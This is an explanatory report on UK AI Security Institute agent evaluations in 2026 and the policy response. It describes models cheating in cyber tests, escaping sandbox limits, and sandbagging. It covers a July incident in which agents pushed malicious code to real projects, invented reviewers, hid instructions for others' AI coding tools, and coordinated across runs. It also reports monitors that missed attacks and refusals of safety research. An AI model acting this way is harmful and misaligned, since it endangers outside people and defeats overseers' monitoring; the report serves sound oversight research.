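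Other models began a task and then stopped trying. On ten unsolved tasks, three older models spent 20% to 60% of their messages claiming that the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. Another model wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend" and blamed its failure on missing program files. These agents might have failed anyway, but their scores don't measure what they could have done if they had kept working.

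Some failures came from a poor fit between model and scaffold. The scaffold required a tool call in every message, but three models included one in less than 75% of their messages. Each time a model left out the call, the scaffold sent a reminder to continue, which used part of the token budget. AISI thought different instructions might have fixed this.

In the same sample, the newest models hardly ever gave up, so some of the improvement since early 2024 may have come from persistence rather than better security skills. Persistence is a real ability for an agent that works alone, but a tester who wants to know whether models have learned to break cryptography would need to separate it from security skill.

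The researchers also looked for faults that could raise a score. An agent could submit any number of flags, so they checked for transcripts short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken scorer, and found none. They did not rerun the tests with the faults fixed, so they could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved. They recommended that testers publish the results of such checks with their scores.

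### Cheating

By 2026 the institute was also finding that agents broke the rules to pass tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. An agent can cheat under this definition without meaning to deceive anyone.

Cyber tasks require agents to attack computers, so the scope determines which attacks count as cheating. An agent is meant to break into the target server, but attacking the computer running the test is cheating.

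The institute used an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions and label any attempt to cheat. Staff compared its labels with examples they had found themselves to estimate how many attempts the monitor missed. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's chart.

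| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure represents 67 of 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 11% to 18%, which includes the rates for the other two OpenAI models, so the order of the three could be due to chance. All the rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and are minimums because the monitor may have missed some. The institute says it found cheating in all its capability evaluations, but these rates cover only its cyber tests.

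Agents cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often got around their sandbox restrictions. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought the way developers train a model has a large effect.

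In one case, testers set up a cyber task wrongly, so no agent could solve it, and this led the model under test to cheat. The mistake would normally only have made the model fail one task, but here it also created a security risk. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

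Asking the models about their behaviour did not reliably reveal cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

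### How much cheating changes a score

Institute staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised a published score. Even if all of GPT-5.4's 67 detected cheating attempts had counted as successes, its success rate would have risen by at most 14 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller, since some attempts fail and the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

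Time horizons can change much more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to reveal hidden tests in one task and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways, and R&D World gives the estimate that excludes the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
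|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its runs were the same in all three rows. The estimates differ so much because the results on METR's few very long tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of those tasks.

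None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the agent might have been able to solve the task by the intended route. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for a skill it didn't use. Leaving them out would be fair only if the agent cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, but an agent may have more reason to cheat when it is stuck. METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's ability.

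METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often agents cheat, so clearer rules may reduce cheating. CAISI has found agents cheating too, and its parent body, NIST, expects the threat to grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

### The search for sandbagging

If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, its developer might miss a dangerous ability and release the model without the right safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that even open-weight models several generations behind the best could underperform subtly when asked to.

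The institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to find out whether models also underperform on purpose without being prompted to. The monitor found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

If the monitor missed nothing and the transcripts were independent, finding no cases in 2,700 would mean, with 95% confidence, that models state such an intention in less than about 0.11% of runs. This limit applies only to what models write, because the monitor could read an agent's output and written reasoning but not the computation inside the model. If a model deliberately underperformed without writing about it, the transcript could look like an ordinary failure.

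The cheating results suggest this is a serious gap, since Claude Opus 4.7 usually cheated without writing any reasoning about it. The search also covered only models from 2025 and earlier, so it provides little evidence about the newest ones.

The institute has also tried probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both the probes and the monitors became less accurate on a larger model doing a task with tools, possibly because they confused honest mistakes with deliberate ones. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned in May 2026 that oversight could get harder, and in December Taylor and colleagues reported that models were becoming harder to monitor.

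### Agents that recognise a test

A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it realises it is being tested. OpenClaw, the agent that identified the institute from inside a sandbox in April 2026, also worked out that it was being tested. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding the same information.

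The researchers had told the agent to learn as much as it could about where it was and why. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find out who is testing it, but not that agents look for this information during ordinary tasks. Removing more clues might not solve the problem, because an agent can also infer from an unusually empty environment that it is being tested.

Another approach is to make the test more realistic. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes a scaffold for testing how models behave when nobody tells them to misbehave. None of the tested models could reliably tell the scaffold's simulated runs from real use. That is encouraging, but the models were judging records of runs, whereas OpenClaw could explore its surroundings. Souly still lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation.

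An agent that recognises a test could score lower or higher as a result. It might hold back to seem less capable. It might also attack a simulated company when it would refuse to attack one it believed was real, and its score would then overstate what it would do for an ordinary user.

### Which faults raise a score and which lower it

| Fault | Effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| Broken task or sandbox | Hides ability |
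| Refusing or giving up | Hides ability |
| Poor fit with the scaffold | Hides ability |
| Token budget too small | Hides ability |
| Sandbagging | Hides ability |
| Undetected cheating that works | Inflates ability |
| False claim to have finished | Inflates ability if the grader accepts it |
| Recognising the test | Could do either |

More of these faults lower scores than raise them, but that doesn't mean scores are usually too low, because the size of each error varies from test to test. One successful cheat on a very long task can outweigh many refusals on short ones. The scoring method also matters, since an agent that falsely claims to have finished might persuade an AI judge but can't pass a capture-the-flag task that way.

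Inflated scores are easier to correct than deflated ones. Agents usually succeed at a hard task only a few times, so a person can read each successful attempt and check how the agent got the answer. Failures are more common, and reading them may reveal a refusal or a broken sandbox but can't prove that the agent did its best.

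## The July 2026 incident and the investigations that followed

Most of AISI's agent tests measure what a model can do, but the institute also runs what it calls alignment tests to see what models do when nobody tells them to misbehave. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, says these tests must determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and describes them as still at an early stage.

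By spring 2026 the results were fairly reassuring. In April Souly reported on tests of whether four leading models, working as coding assistants in an AI lab, would sabotage safety research. Souly found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. A researcher can see an open refusal and give the work to someone else, so it isn't sabotage. But the refusals also left fewer chances to see whether the models would have done the work honestly.

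The same month, AISI published work on how environmental factors affect models, which aimed to explain when and why they sometimes act against their users' intentions. None of this gave much warning of the July incident, because a coding assistant has little reason to attack third parties, whereas an agent on a cyber range is instructed to break into systems.

### The tests and the alert

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. In each run, the agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data.

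The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. The institute gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had started up to three days earlier.

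Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated searches and their own reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a number that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
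|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to cross the line, and the runs were independent, there would have been only about a 2% chance that Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs that did. The runs were not fully independent, though, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The comparison also assumes that faults in the test affected both models equally often.

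The number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions because, according to AISI, most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

### What the agents did

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software in the hope that the real target will install it. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the institute's technical report, says the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. The Record reports that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had no connection to the test.

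The agent then used deception to try to get the change approved. It invented several people, one of whom claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. When a member of the public warned that the change was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned the timing of the false review to make the support look independent. It also sent messages and files to real people and hid instructions where their AI coding tools might read and follow them.

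Some agents also helped each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. AISI found that later agents discovered and used these. An agent starting a new run normally has no information about earlier runs, but open internet access let these agents leave messages and resources for later ones.

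A maintainer refused the malicious change. The member of the public who suspected it had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence that the attacks caused real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI acknowledged that several attacks nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

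The agents reached the outside world through a connection the institute had given them. None of them escaped from its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems.

### How far the test design was to blame

Willison was most surprised that the institute had run the agents without any network sandboxing. With the classifiers off as well, Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

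AISI responded to this kind of criticism in its report, saying that permissive conditions help testers find the most a model can do and were common in frontier model testing. But it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its failure to use finer network controls in this test is harder to defend because it already used them in all its other tests.

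Willison is right about containment, since an agent without a route to GitHub could not have deceived anyone there. But the open connection does not explain why some agents deceived people, why one model accounted for nine of the ten runs, or why the investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 runs.

AISI also pointed out that the public cannot use these models under the conditions of the test. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models, because its customers normally use it without safety classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers it only to invited organisations for defensive security work, and without the classifiers in Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

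Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new models were, according to Out-Law. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with what happened at the institute, a government body that reported the behaviour and partly blamed its own set-up.

### Persistence and faulty tasks

The institute's main explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the challenge and kept looking for another way when they got stuck. Nobody told them to deceive people, but they had instructions to persist, and the prompt in the most serious run included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The same persistence helps newer models score well on capture-the-flag tasks, which older models often abandoned.

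Later experiments support this explanation. The institute placed several models in simulated versions of the situation and examined why they stopped short of an attack. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and some other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A persistent agent can therefore still respect limits, but Mythos 5 was persistent and had too little concern for them.

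Faulty tasks made the problem worse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. Its earlier work on cheating included a similar case, in which an agent given an unsolvable task tried to get into the institute's testing systems.

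But the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The faults were therefore not necessary for the behaviour, though they may have made it more frequent. The *Incident Report* does not give separate rates for faulty and sound runs, which would show how much the faults contributed.

### Missing rules and the tests of GPT-6 Astra

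The institute had not told the agents to avoid attacking people through the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release soon provided evidence on how much an explicit rule would help.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model faced a hard cyber challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model usually began with a summary of those attempts. The test used Petri, a tool in which other AI models write the response to every command, so no command reached a real network.

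GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. A typical attack began when Astra concluded that some software in the simulated network came from a real open-source project. It then studied the project's maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, created a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the change. Some runs ended before the agent reached that last step, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

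These rates do not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because an automated process created the scenarios using guidance on what was likely to produce the behaviour, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The comparison between models is more informative because they faced the same kind of situation.

To test the effect of a clearer rule, the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early trials. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). If Mythos 5 responds to rules similarly, the missing rule was probably an important cause of the July incident. But the 95% Wilson interval for the second rate is 3% to 19%, so a tester who relied on the rule alone would still have to expect some attacks.

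In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older OpenAI models never asked. No person was present to refuse, so Inspect's standard agent always sent an automatic reply instructing the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic.

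Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. When the institute later repeated the test, the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks were still outside its task, but this makes them weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

OpenAI, by contrast, said its own tests showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because the institute studied one narrow situation and OpenAI's claim covers many. OpenAI updated the model's system card on 9 September to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

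### Whether Mythos 5 thought the people were real

In August the institute could not say to what extent Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional exercise. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like a mistake than evidence of a willingness to harm people.

In the original run, the summary that replaced the agent's earlier history described real people as simulated, so the agent could later treat a wrong guess from early in the run as established fact. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the agent's notes.

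The researchers took the summary from shortly before the malicious code change and removed the misleading wording. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including statements that the maintainers were not among the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Some copies of the model continued the task while another AI model simulated the results of their commands. Other copies answered direct questions about the maintainer.

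With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But when it continued the task, it kept pursuing the attack, and it did so in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it pursued the attack in three of 25 runs.

The order not to attack therefore had a much larger effect than the facts about who would be harmed. But the summary still listed the attack among its suggested next steps, so the model had contradictory notes. A tester would also normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have had more effect. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack even if the model was only preparing one, so not all 25 runs involved a completed attempt.

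Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and checked how often each appeared when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file that gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 12%, it cited the computer's 2026 date, although that was the correct year. Some answers used circular reasoning: a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger.

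All the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. Mythos 5 also made this claim more often as its attack progressed. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs. It judged that the new evidence in 18 of them pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and it found evidence for a link in only one.

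Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seemed to favour whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Lack of ability probably does not explain this, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

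Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate set of incidents. In its own cyber tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

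In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during its attack, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise these results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it did so less often while pursuing the task.

Neither investigation can establish what Mythos 5 believed, because both depend partly on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. But the experiments show that a sincere, well-founded belief that it was in a simulation is a poor explanation for its behavior. Clear evidence against that belief changed the model's statements much more than its actions.

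### The same behaviour in other models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through the 100 scenarios from the GPT-6 Astra tests. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Simulated runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
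| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 did this far more often in the simulations than it took any unsanctioned action in the real tests (21%). The simulated scenarios start after other approaches have failed, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its history in 153 of its 200 runs.

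Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the attack were easier or if it were more capable. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but that the institute and Anthropic explain the improvement differently. Anthropic attributes it to better training. In its study of its own incidents, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of that training.

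The institute thinks the newer models may instead have realised that researchers were testing their alignment. They raised this possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so the newer models' low scores may not hold outside a test. The two explanations could both be true, and the published results do not show how much each contributes.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built its own simulation of a cyber challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models scored 1% or less in the institute's test. In Anthropic's version, they acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic's results suggest that a developer using only the institute's scenarios could wrongly conclude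 that it had nearly solved the problem.

The problem extends beyond these two companies. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, as well as the earlier attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Outside review

The institute was investigating an incident that its own test had allowed, and Anthropic was investigating its own model, so both had reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Anthropic might prefer to stress the unusual test conditions, for example, and the institute the model's behaviour. But each was fairly critical of itself. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

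The two organisations shared their findings while they worked, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. The organisations published separate reports on 23 October. Because they had discussed the evidence, their agreement on Mythos 5 is weaker confirmation than two fully independent investigations would have provided.

METR is to review the July incident as a more independent check. The institute said in August that it intended to commission the review, and in October that it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. The review was still to come when the institute published its October report. METR also has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

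### New controls on the tests

The institute announced three main changes in August. It would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, so that staff would have to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It would monitor tests as they ran, so that it could flag or block actions outside the task. It would also check that each task was correctly specified and that an agent could solve it by the intended route.

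The new network controls would have kept the agents away from GitHub, and live monitoring could have shortened the three days before anyone noticed. Checks on the tasks would have removed some of the pressure to look for another route. According to iTnews, the institute also began auditing an archive of nearly four million messages from past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Anthropic wrote later that month that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. By then the institute had also begun to monitor tests as they ran. AISI (2026), the institute's summary of the October investigation, says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

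Monitoring may be the least certain of these protections. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's attack on PyPI. The monitor detected no real harm because the model had claimed that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, so the institute's monitors need to check an agent's connections and actions as well as what it writes.

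The institute still disables safeguards for some tests, as it did when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy. The network controls and monitoring now have to provide most of the protection for people outside those tests.

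## What UK policy has taken from the findings, 2024 to December 2026

AISI could change its own tests after the July incident, but it has no power over how companies build or release their models, and rules for that have to come from ministers and Parliament. By December 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had publicly quoted the institute's warnings to argue for an international agreement. But according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

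Timing alone is weak evidence that a finding led to a decision. AI was constantly in the news in 2026, and ministers had other reasons to act, including a cyber attack on a government department. The evidence is much stronger when the decision-maker cites the institute or one of its results.

### Ministers and the trends report

The government promoted the *Frontier AI Trends Report* with a press release on 18 December 2025, titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The release included several results on agents, among them the rise in success on hour-long software tasks and the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks. Narayan, then a junior minister, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of how the government thinks about AI.

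Ministers proposed no new rules in response to these numbers. The government said the report did not aim to recommend policy, and promised only to keep investing in testing and AI science. The government also slightly misdescribed one result, saying that the first expert-level cyber task a model completed needed "up to 10 years of experience", when the institute's expert level starts at ten years.

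The release also said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. About seven months later, agents under test attacked real people, so ministers could no longer rely on that reassurance.

Some of the institute's influence leaves no public record. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the time, so findings could reach Downing Street without anyone citing them in a speech. Ministers may therefore have considered a result even if they never cited it.

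### Cyber results and the NCSC

In spring 2026 AISI published work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. It appears in AISI's list of publications between the March tests on cyber ranges and the April results for Claude Mythos Preview, so it was probably not a response to Mythos Preview, although staff may already have known those results.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, is another case where the timing could mislead. The government promised in November to pass it, after a year of striking results on the ranges, but ministers were legislating on cyber security well before the July incident. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, one peer contrasted the government's work on cyber security with its hesitation over a similar approach to AI safety.

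### After the July incident

AISI briefed the NCSC on the day it discovered the incident, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The NCSC then supported the security work that allowed AISI to resume most of its testing around the start of October. Here a finding about agents led directly to a change in government practice, but the new controls apply only to AISI's own tests.

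MPs asked more about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September on behalf of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asking what companies had to report after such an incident and whether those requirements were adequate. Her letter did not mention AISI's incident, which had been public for a month.

Another committee chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation later that month. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan named no incident or test result, and did not promise or rule out a law.

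Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials gave evidence on the final panel. The MPs planned to compare this evidence with the protections in the cyber security bill, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

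### Two committees and the case for new law

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends banning the most dangerous uses of AI and penalising organisations whose use of AI damages human rights. The government had two months to respond.

The July incident probably had little to do with the committee's call for a bill, which came six weeks after AISI disclosed the incident. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and noted that many high-profile developments had come after it finished taking evidence. In its summary, it bases the case for a bill on harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places.

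The Joint Committee on Human Rights also describes agents as "small, specialised pieces of software". A bill that defined agents this way might not cover the general-purpose models that AISI tests.

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, and its concerns are closer to the institute's. The committee pointed to agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including that there is no legal power to obtain models for testing, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

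The committee praised AISI but stressed that it "is not a regulator". If the institute judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, no law requires the developer to act. Several of the other gaps concern the period before release, when a company is training a model or using it internally. A test just before release would miss harm that had already occurred.

### The institute's paper on best practice

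UK policy on technical standards came before the institute's paper on the subject. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain wanted to help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

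The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its response to that commitment, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), on 12 October. The paper draws on AISI's three years of testing to set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI's own July incident fits that description, since the harm came from agents in a laboratory.

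The paper has no legal force. The AI Security Institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop the practices with companies and other governments. The results could later inform formal technical standards, which tend to have more influence because buyers and regulators can refer to them.

On the same day, Narayan promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary", but spoke more about expertise than about law. Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

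The comparison supports building expertise, but it also supports the case for giving AISI legal powers, because the factory inspectors, unlike AISI, had a law to enforce and a right to enter the mills.

### The Prime Minister's statement

The best-documented link between the institute and a government decision dates from 30 November 2026. While answering questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. The institute published the letter, from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

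In the passages Burnham read out, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They believed AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

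Burnham told the MPs that the intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The passages in Byrne's transcript contain no test results. The warning about oversight matches AISI's published work on monitoring, but the more direct public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic.

The next day, AISI announced that OpenAI's models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The result would have supported Burnham's argument, but the government's 30 November announcement doesn't mention it, so there is no public evidence that the result influenced the decision.

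Burnham proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
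- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham went further in person on the third principle and suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and to AI companies, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister.

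The domestic measures in the same statement came instead from the government's suspicion that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports come from victims, not from AISI's tests, and the increase may partly reflect greater awareness of such attacks.

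The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

### What has legal force

| Step | What it drew on from AISI | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Press release on the trends report, December 2025 | Scores on software and cyber tasks | None |
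| Work with the NCSC on cyber defence, spring 2026 | Joint research | None |
| New controls on AISI's tests, August to October 2026 | Findings from the July incident | None outside the institute |
| Call for an AI bill, September 2026 | No agent results in the summary | None, unless Parliament passes such a bill |
| Best-practice paper, October 2026 | Three years of testing | None |
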